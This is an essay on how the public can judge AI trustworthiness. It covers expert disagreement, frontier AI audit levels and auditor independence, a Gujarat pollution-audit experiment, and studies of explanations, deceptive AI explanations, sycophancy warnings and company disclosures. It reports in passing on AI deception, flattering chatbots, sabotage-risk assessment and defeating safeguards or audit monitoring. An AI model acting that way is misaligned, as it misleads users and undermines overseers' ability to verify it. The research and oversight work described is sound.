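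Novak's contract with the developer is a reason to doubt him. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Osei may have interests too, such as a grant to study the dangers of AI. A bias common to a whole field is harder for the councillor to notice, and many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it.

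Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but they can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. If Novak said last spring that nobody would get past another model's safeguards within a month, and teenagers did it in a weekend, the councillor can count that against him without knowing any biology. Track records are much less useful for rare disasters. If nobody makes a weapon with the model in the next five years, either expert could still have been right about what it can do.

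The arguments and the two sides' interests favour Osei, but not decisively. Goldman calls his own conclusions mixed, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether laypeople can reliably reach a better-justified judgement when experts conflict. The councillor could stay undecided and ask for a longer test by someone whom neither the developer nor Osei chose.

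### What a full audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing AI developers. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if audits became normal. The plan covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would use confidential information to check these companies' claims about safety and security, and to compare their practices with laws, industry standards and their own policies.

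The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- people misusing a model, for example to launch cyberattacks
- a model doing harm that nobody intended, such as deleting critical files
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data
- harm that arises from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge its developer. The developer might submit its best-behaved chatbot while its own staff use a more powerful model with fewer safeguards. An engineer might connect the approved model to a new tool a week after the audit. The public website might be secure while the servers that store the model are not, so that a thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards.

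The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as the reasoning it writes out before answering, and "white-box" access covers all of its internal workings. Auditors may also need training data, incident reports, interviews with staff, and a version of the model without its safeguards, since testing the model with safeguards doesn't show what would happen if somebody defeated them. To protect secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises, or the company could show certain documents to only a few auditors.

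The plan has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how confident an auditor can be. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor relies on | What the public could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box tests, a few internal documents and largely the company's word | A short test of this model found no sign of a particular danger | More skilful testers might find the danger, or staff may not do what the documents describe |
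| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, interviews and repeats of some of the company's tests | The company tested this model as it said and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas nobody sampled, secret projects or sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company's main safety claims are very probably true, and it has not hidden a major training run | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
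| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The company is complying even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible during 2027 with heavy investment. They recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced.

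If a developer has promised to test every new model for dangerous abilities, a level 1 audit would mainly show how one model did in the auditor's own tests. A level 2 audit could confirm that the developer kept its promise for that model. Unless the audit reached level 3, the public could conclude that the developer keeps the promise for every model only by assuming that the others were similar.

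Few people will read the details of an audit report. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", because the public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. A headline saying that a developer had passed a safety audit could therefore lead people to trust the developer too much, even if the audit was honest and the report described its limits. An old audit can also mislead people, so under the plan, certificates would lapse when a company makes an important change.

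### What evaluators get, and on whose terms

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the start of 2026 had only the access that ordinary users have. Those who tested a model before release rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. Some found that the developer had changed the model during the test or had limited how many questions they could send. Developers often refused to promise not to train later models on the evaluators' questions, and such training could make the same test useless next time.

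Evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts with each developer, and the developer has a lot of influence over what they test, when they test it and what they publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer may lose access to its next model, and that risk can affect how evaluators write their reports even if nobody threatens them.

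Some evaluators have had better access. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. METR reviewed the unredacted version of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. But Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of any leading developer's safety culture and no outside testing of Chinese models before release. The specialist organisations probably employed only a few hundred people in total.

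### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in India tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The factories chose and paid these firms. The state certified the auditors, made them renew their certificates every two years, and could ban them for filing false reports. Yet a factory could reportedly buy an audit for $200–300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

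Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to try out a different system over two years. Their study covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), while factories under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average.
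3. Independent engineers took 20% of the readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the old rules to compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors reported 73% of factories as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

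The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement was not just a result of more honest firms signing up.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say for certain which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomised that part.

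### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors when a developer selects and pays them and decides whether to invite them back. The experiment is good evidence that such a conflict can corrupt qualified people, and that better incentives can make the same people more honest. It also shows that certification alone does not ensure honesty, since the auditors who invented readings were certified. Repeating tests could be easier with AI, because a second evaluator can test an exact copy of the model if the developer keeps the version the first one tested.

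Other parts of the experiment would be harder to copy. Particulates have a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a large gap between two readings is suspicious. But two honest evaluators can disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous because they asked it different questions or defined danger differently. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while AI has few qualified evaluators and few leading developers. Random assignment might send a cybersecurity specialist to judge a biological risk, so an independent body would probably have to choose among evaluators with the right skills.

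The factories also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the study. If a developer can publish an unfavourable audit, apologise and launch anyway, a more honest auditor may inform the public without changing what the developer does. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

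Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 towards alternative ways to pay AI auditors, but they don't recommend a particular one. Their suggestions include payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund, and an industry levy. Evidence from Gujarat provides some support for a central fund, as long as developers also lose the power to pick the auditor.

### Audits that reward box-ticking

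Under Gujarat's old system, a clean report was not a good reason to trust a factory. In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argues that an audit supports trust only if it reveals whether somebody is trustworthy, and that an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy isn't worth having.

According to O'Neill, audits and other forms of accountability are meant to give people an incentive to behave well and to give outsiders evidence they can use. An audit can do one without the other. A 300-page report might frighten a developer's managers into testing more carefully, yet be incomprehensible to the public, as some medical consent forms are to the patients who sign them. A one-word verdict is easy to understand but may hide doubtful assumptions, as school league tables do when they treat grades in every subject as equivalent.

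She also warns that measuring performance with tick-boxes can make performance worse: "People are watching the boxes and not the patient." A checklist for AI developers might ask whether a company has a safety policy, hires outside testers and publishes a report. A careless company could tick every box with a policy that permits any launch, testers who had one weekend, and a report that leaves out what they found. The paperwork might also take engineers at a more careful company away from a serious problem. To avoid this, auditors need the freedom to follow up anything suspicious and to keep some of their tests secret.

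O'Neill finds it striking that public trust fell over the same decades in which accountability grew, and thinks more accountability may have been the wrong remedy. But some of the fall could have been warranted, because inspections uncover failures, and she accepts that there was malpractice. A fall in trust after an audit is therefore a bad sign only if the company deserved more trust than it was left with.

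### Legal options

In late 2026, much of the outside testing of AI models was still voluntary. The US executive order of June lets developers refuse to submit their models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, if they can find any. Signatories are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, but signing is optional. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and Chinese developers had not signed.

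**Mandatory testing** would stop the developers with the most to hide from opting out. It would also make a developer's silence easier to interpret, since everyone would know that a result existed. But a law can only require tests that somebody has thought of, and developers may prepare their models for those tests and neglect other dangers. If the law let each developer hire its own tester, it would recreate the system that failed in Gujarat.

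Evaluators who work inside a company could see things that pre-release tests would miss, such as a powerful model that only employees use or a manager overruling the safety team. Anthropic has said it will accept such evaluators. The main risk is that they come to depend on the company they evaluate. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had let some Boeing employees act as its representatives. Brundage and colleagues report that in internal surveys 39% of these representatives perceived undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Evaluators inside an AI developer should therefore have an outside employer, change companies regularly, and be able to report to a regulator without the developer's permission.

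**Licensing** would give the public a credential to look for. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and a body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. The field is small, so strict requirements might leave too few evaluators, but a licence that is too easy to get would reassure people without good reason. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that the inspections would matter more than the licence.

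**Protection for whistleblowers** helps expose deliberate concealment, which cheaper audits are poor at detecting. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report certain serious dangers to the authorities. Employees can describe a meeting that left no record, but they may see only part of what happened, and some have grudges. OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed was partly about contact with METR, so laws should also specify what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

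These options work best together because each covers a different gap. If lawmakers could pass only one, mandatory testing by evaluators that developers don't choose or pay would probably help the public most. Protecting whistleblowers would be cheaper and quicker, and would help even without an audit.

### Questions to ask of any audit

If the developer chose the auditor, it helps to know whether the developer approached others first and whether it can replace this one next year. An auditor assigned by a regulator deserves more confidence, as long as it has the right skills.

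An auditor's independence depends partly on who pays it and what else they pay it for. Enron paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an honest audit could have cost the auditor far more than the audit fee. A fixed fee is better than one that depends on the result, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again.

An auditor's report should name the models, documents and staff that the auditor asked for and didn't get, and say which statements the auditor accepted without checking. It should also identify the version of the model and how long the auditor had access to it. If the developer refused a request without a good reason, readers should assume that the answer might have been unwelcome.

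The best evidence that a bad result would have been published is a contract, signed before the work began, that lets the auditor publish whatever it finds and limits the developer to correcting factual errors and removing genuine secrets. Without such a contract, readers can check whether the auditor has ever published a damaging report about a client. If it has audited many developers and never criticised any of them, its approval gives readers very little reason to trust a developer.

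## Explanations and labels that raise trust in AI systems

Most chatbot users will never read an audit of the developer, but they do see information in the product itself, such as the chatbot's reasons for its answers, confidence scores, links to sources, quality seals and warning banners. This information is supposed to help people decide which answers to trust, but in many experiments it increased their trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

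### Telling good advice from bad

Information about an AI system helps people if it raises their trust in good advice and lowers their trust in bad advice. If it raises their trust in both, it inflates trust. Suppose a clerk receives 100 answers from a chatbot, 80 right and 20 wrong, and has to accept or reject each one. The table shows how three hypothetical kinds of explanation might affect her decisions.

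| What the clerk sees | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Explanations that help her spot errors | 70 | 5 | 85 |
| Explanations that inflate her trust | 76 | 17 | 79 |
| Explanations that make her wary of everything | 40 | 5 | 55 |

The clerk makes more correct decisions with the explanations that inflate her trust than she did with no explanations, but she catches only three errors instead of ten. An employer who looked only at her total would think the explanations had worked. Researchers can make the same mistake when an AI system is more accurate than the people using it, because people then score better by following it blindly. To avoid this, researchers need to report responses to right and wrong advice separately. Most researchers measure reliance, and only some also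 ask about trust.

### Explanations with no content

In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information to the request.

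Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how explanations affect trust in a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten got real ones about calories and nutrients. Their median ratings of trust in the algorithm and its recommendations were 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, respectively. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

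The groups were tiny, and every participant had a background in IT. The empty explanations also included the claim that the recommended meal would give "the best result", and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. This claim may have influenced them more than the empty reasoning did. Still, the app would display the same sentences if its algorithm were broken, so any trust they produce fails the causal test. Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing real explanations with empty ones, not just with no explanation, to find out how much the content matters. Most of the experiments below lack this comparison.

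### An experiment with medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested substantive explanations. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 questions each about which of five drugs to prescribe. For each question, students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Some students also saw the model's reasoning. More accurate students earned more money. The advice was right 73% of the time, while the students had scored 62% on their own in a preliminary test.

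In this experiment, "accuracy" means the share of points that students put on the correct drug. When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, they cut it from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. The average effect was positive because the AI was usually right:

*0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points*

Based on the same figures, the benefits and harms of explanations cancel out on average when *p* × 6.3 = (1 − *p*) × 4.9, where *p* is the AI's accuracy. This makes *p* about 44%. Explanations would do net harm with a less accurate AI if the two effects stayed the same size.

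The break-even point varies greatly between groups.

| Students | AI right: accuracy without → with explanations | AI wrong: accuracy without → with explanations | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.4% → 93.7% | 14.3% → 9.4% | 44% |
| Shown a single recommendation | 89.0% → 95.6% | 10.4% → 7.3% | 32% |
| Shown two options with probabilities | 85.7% → 91.7% | 18.2% → 11.6% | 52% |
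| Had first favoured the correct drug | 96.2% → 96.8% | 35.7% → 21.3% | 96% |
| Had first favoured a wrong drug | 74.6% → 88.4% | 4.9% → 3.6% | 9% |

Students who had started out wrong gained a great deal from explanations. Students who had already favoured the correct drug could gain almost nothing from an explanation and risked losing a lot. They would benefit overall only if the AI were right on at least 96% of the questions they had got right themselves. An explanation that improves average results can therefore harm the people best able to catch the AI's mistakes.

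The 44% is a rough figure, and the break-even point could be as low as 19% or as high as 62% at the extremes of the paper's confidence intervals. The figure also assumes that a point lost to bad advice matters as much as a point gained from good advice. If a lost point mattered twice as much, as it might when the wrong drug is dangerous, the break-even point would be 61%. The effects might also change with the AI's accuracy, since students would presumably become warier of an AI that was wrong half the time.

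An earlier version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives different figures for the same 3,855 decisions. Its abstract gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would put the break-even point at 52%. Its main text gives 6.0 and 4.4, for a break-even point of 42%, and its table matches the later version. The pattern is the same in each set of figures, but the inconsistency is a reason not to rely on their exact sizes.

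Khanna and colleagues think explanations cause harm because a language model writes equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers, while readers take a convincing reason as a sign that the answer is right. If so, the explanation is no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1), and students should go by the AI's accuracy alone. Suppose a student gives a drug a 30% chance of being correct, and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs, the student should raise that estimate to 82%. But when the advice was correct, students who saw explanations reacted as if the AI were 88% accurate, which would raise the estimate to 93%. Students without explanations reacted as if it were 84% accurate. Some of this extra trust was probably good judgement, because people can recognise a right answer. But students also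 treated the AI as more than 73% accurate when it was wrong, and explanations made this worse.

Showing probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, gave students some protection against bad advice. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students who saw probabilities put about eight more points on the correct drug than those who saw a single recommendation. With explanations, the advantage shrank to about four points. The researchers conclude that explanations turn stated uncertainty into false confidence, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance as the reason for the difference between the two formats.

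### Explanations written to deceive

The medical students got explanations that were mistaken but not dishonest. A person or company that wants to mislead people can also have a model write reasons for a claim that the person or company knows is false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) report a first study of this in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing as honest AI systems*. They asked 128 people to judge 14 news headlines before and after reading an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. Honest explanations raised people's scores from 53% to 84% on true headlines and from 63% to 79% on false ones. Deceptive explanations lowered the scores to 42% on true headlines and 26% on false ones. People trusted the explanations about equally whether the researchers attributed them to a human fact-checker or an AI system.

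Every explanation in that study also told people whether the headline was true, so the verdict alone might have changed their minds. A larger study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), separated the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. Its 1,192 participants each rated 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI verdict and could change their rating. About half the participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and the rest also saw a reason. Roughly half the verdicts were wrong.

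A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. The verdict alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the total change in both cases.

The title's claim that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones is less secure. Deceptive explanations did change ratings more, by 0.29 points on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The difference may also arise simply because ratings had more room to move in the deceptive direction. Someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point but down by three.

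People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected from deceptive reasons. People who said they knew the subject were more likely to believe a false headline that came with one. But people believed false headlines less when the reason didn't logically support the verdict.

Some of the trivia results are doubtful because the paper's example of an honest explanation says that a plane's black box is black, when it is bright orange. The conference version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), covers only the 589 people who rated headlines. The researchers also discarded weak explanations, so their results show what a liar could do by selecting GPT-3's stronger ones. Newer models can write far better explanations, both honest and dishonest.

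### Seals and warnings

A seal or label is quicker to read than an explanation. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people, mostly software and AI practitioners, about prototype labels that graded AI models on properties such as accuracy and energy use. The labels resembled the European Union's energy labels for appliances. Interviewees liked their simplicity, and one called them "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Their trust depended heavily on who had issued the label, but they disagreed about whether developers should certify their own models or have a third party do it.

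Interviews can't show whether labels change what people do, and the experiments that Fischer and colleagues review had mixed results. One found that trust labels for AI increased trust, and another found no evidence that they did. One possible explanation is that labels affect trust mostly when people already find a system moderately trustworthy. A rise in trust would be desirable only if the label appeared mainly on good systems.

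Warnings are supposed to lower trust. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested them on 2,610 people who each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified, as in Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiments on flattery. Some people saw no banner above the chat, and others saw one of three:

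- a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a warning that it might agree with them "even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, plus a statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being

The first banner, the kind that recent legislative proposals focus on, had no detectable effect. The other two slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations for its morals and 0.11 for its performance. But neither warning reliably made people less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, since the confidence intervals include a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt.

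A pollster who asked only about trust would have concluded that these warnings worked. Ibrahim and colleagues, three of whom now work at Microsoft or Google DeepMind, suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not change. People may also assume that flattery works only on others. Because everyone in the experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, we don't know whether the warnings would have lowered trust in an honest one just as much. If so, they would make people warier without helping them tell flattering chatbots from honest ones.

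### When explanations lower trust or catch errors

Explanations don't always raise trust. In *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*, Biessmann, Teubner and Schmidt describe an experiment in which 200 people decided, with help from an AI system, whether short texts were positive or negative. For some of them, the system highlighted the words that had influenced it or showed how confident it was. These people followed its advice less often and made more mistakes as a result. They rejected correct advice when the system reported low confidence, but often failed to notice when its advice was wrong. One of the three researchers worked at Amazon, which sells AI services, though the result is unfavorable to the industry.

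In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence that explanations can help people catch errors. They argue that people choose how much effort to spend on checking. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, people may well skip it and accept the answer. For example, someone who asks an AI to estimate the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of estimates for each ingredient, because those are just as hard to check. An explanation that shows a route through a large maze is more useful, because following the route is much easier than finding it.

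In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. On harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice. The benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right.

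This account fits the medical experiment fairly well. A student who doesn't know which drug is right can't easily check three sentences about cholesterol and heart disease, so an explanation makes the answer more persuasive but no easier to verify. The account also suggests that explanations of computer code or arithmetic, which people can run or recalculate, should do better than explanations of medical or legal advice. However, many questions people ask chatbots don't have one correct answer that anyone can verify, as mazes do.

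The effect of an explanation also depends on whether its quality matches the quality of the answer. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays with an AI system that made mistakes in both its findings and its explanations. Explanations improved their performance when sound reasons came with right findings and faulty reasons with wrong ones. Explanations that contained correct statements misled them when the AI's finding was wrong. Written explanations in particular led to overreliance.

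The benefits also vary with the task and the reader. In one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident than the AI's prediction alone did, but no more accurate. In another, explanations produced the best results both when the AI's advice was right and when it was wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI who had answered correctly switched to the AI's wrong answer 73% of the time when it came with a written explanation. Bar charts misled people with AI experience most often, 59% of the time. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a meta-analysis found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that explanations did not improve it further on average, though helpful and harmful explanations could well have cancelled out.

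### Designs that help, and what they cost

**Links to sources** have some of the best evidence for raising warranted trust. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an invented chatbot. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. However, sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did. Sources also take time to read, and chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support what they say. Two of the five researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells a chatbot that provides links.

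People in the same experiment also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This evidence is weaker because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. But a developer could still act on it by having its chatbot point out contradictions in its explanations instead of hiding them.

**Showing how an AI system reached its advice** can backfire. In the experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with AI advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Some of them could see whether the photographs and specifications pointed to the same conclusion. When the two agreed, these people took the agreement as proof and followed the advice more, although the AI was no more likely to be right. When the two conflicted, they didn't use that information. The researchers propose showing only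 conflicts and explaining what they mean, but they haven't tested this.

**Cognitive forcing** means making people think before they can accept an answer, for instance by making them wait for the AI's explanation. In an earlier study that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, it led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a developer that judged its designs by customer satisfaction would have rejected the most effective ones.

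**Selective explanations** would appear only when they are likely to help. Khanna and colleagues calculate that explaining the AI's advice only to weaker students would have raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 if everyone received explanations. They did not test this on new students. A hospital that adopted it would have to identify its weaker doctors and withhold explanations from the rest. They also consider explaining only the answers in which the AI is most confident, but the AI was right on 74.4% of those answers, compared with 73.4% overall, so its confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes.

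These drawbacks give developers a reason to prefer designs that inflate trust. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more confident in their answers, happier with the chatbot's justifications and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Developers often train models on which answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones, which is probably why chatbots explain themselves without being asked. A developer gives up some customer satisfaction if it tests its explanations separately on right and wrong answers and keeps a less popular design because it helps users catch errors. Doing so is modest evidence that the developer cares about its users, and outsiders can repeat the test on the finished product.

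## Company disclosures that inform and those that only reassure

Besides the explanations and labels that accompany a chatbot's answers, the company that makes it publishes documents about its own tests and policies. Some of these documents help readers learn unwelcome facts, while others mainly make the company look open. Experiments suggest that looking open is enough to raise trust.

### What developers publish

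Developers often publish a model report, also called a model card or system card, when they release a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes these reports as public records of safety testing, such as tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. Developers also publish other kinds of documents that suit different readers.

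| Document | What it usually contains | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model report | Test results, known weaknesses and safeguards | Researchers, and businesses that build on the model |
| Safety policy | The test results that would make the developer delay a launch or add safeguards | Regulators, journalists and investors, who can compare it with later conduct |
| Test materials | The code and questions behind a result | Specialists who can run the test again |
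| Incident report | What went wrong and what the developer did about it | Regulators, security teams and the people affected |
| Privacy and usage policies | What happens to conversations, and which uses are forbidden | Anyone who uses the product |

Developers disclose technical information more consistently than safety information. In a review of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90% covered technical categories, while many safety-critical categories appeared in fewer than half.

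Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that the 13 developers it reviews increasingly share information privately instead of publishing it. Large technology companies founded Partnership on AI, so this is partly the industry's view of itself. Private reports can be useful, since a developer may describe an incident more frankly to a regulator than to the press. But the public then has to trust the regulator to act on what it learns.

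### O'Neill's conditions applied to an IBM report

O'Neill argues that openness helps people place trust well only if the information is accessible, intelligible, usable and assessable. That means people must be able to find it, understand it, use it in a decision they face, and check whether it is true, either themselves or through someone acting for them.

A document can meet some of these conditions and fail others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much 13 developers disclose and found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI did not explain whether the company removes users' data from its training material when they ask for deletion. Anyone can find these policies, but they don't help someone decide whether to tell a chatbot about a diagnosis.

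IBM's 2025 report on its Granite 3.3 models scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, but an outsider could check some of its claims much more easily than others.

| What IBM disclosed | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Risk scores, such as 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaks of personal information | Yes. IBM released the model, along with code and prompts for repeating its risk tests |
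| The main sources of its licensed data | Partly. The sellers could confirm their own contracts |
| A cost of about $10 million to build one of its models | Only roughly, without seeing IBM's accounts |
| The energy and water it used in training | Only with help from whoever runs the data centre |

The report is accessible, and its risk scores are unusually assessable. It is less intelligible. IBM explains that a high score is good, but most readers couldn't tell whether 0.87 for deception is good enough. A bank choosing a model for customer service could run the same tests on a competing model and compare the scores, but a member of the public could do little with them.

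The scores that Wan and colleagues quote are for an earlier version, Granite 3.0, so anyone relying on version 3.3 would need to repeat the tests. No developer, including IBM, disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its ability tests. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without being very able.

IBM could make its tests repeatable partly because it gives the model away. A developer that keeps its model secret can't offer outsiders the same check, and publishing detailed questions about biological weapons could be dangerous. In such cases an auditor would have to assess the model.

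### Experiments on open companies

In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to rate invented companies. They described each company with five statements and varied all five. The table shows how much some of the statements raised a company's rating compared with the least favourable alternative.

| Statement about the company | Rise in rating |
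|---|---|
| It gives full explanations of how its AI works | 1.82 |
| It foresees its technology's benefits for society and listens to customers | 1.52 |
| It gives selective explanations of how its AI works | 0.87 |
| It follows international standards, not just its own | 0.62 |
| Its AI can handle a variety of complex environments | 0.14 |

A company with the least favourable version of every statement would score about 2.9, and full explanations alone would raise that to about 4.7. Yet participants only read that the company provided explanations and never saw any. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people may expect others in society to evaluate the technology for them. That would be a sensible reason for trust if somebody did examine the explanations.

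The performance statement described how many kinds of situations the technology could handle, and every company's technology worked in ordinary ones. This makes the small effect of performance less surprising, and it means the result doesn't show that people would overlook frequent failures.

In *The responsibility to inform*, Xu and Dong (2026) showed 270 Americans and 275 people in China a blog post from a fictitious company. One version described the company's training data, its product's known limitations, an independent ethics board and ways to appeal. The other was vague and promotional. The detailed post raised people's readiness to use the product by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 1.4 in China. The readiness questions also covered whether people understood the product and felt able to use it, so readiness isn't the same as trust.

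*Beyond the code*, which reports an online experiment with 537 people, likewise found that signals of transparency increased people's trust in an AI system and its parent company, which in turn improved their satisfaction with their relationship with the company.

Neither Prissé and colleagues nor Xu and Dong varied a real company's conduct. Prissé and colleagues varied descriptions of conduct, such as whether a company listened to customers, but participants couldn't check whether the descriptions were true. Xu and Dong's detailed post combined openness with better oversight, so their experiment can't separate their effects. BrightPathAI and its ethics board were also fictional, so a dishonest start-up could publish the same post and might well get the same response.

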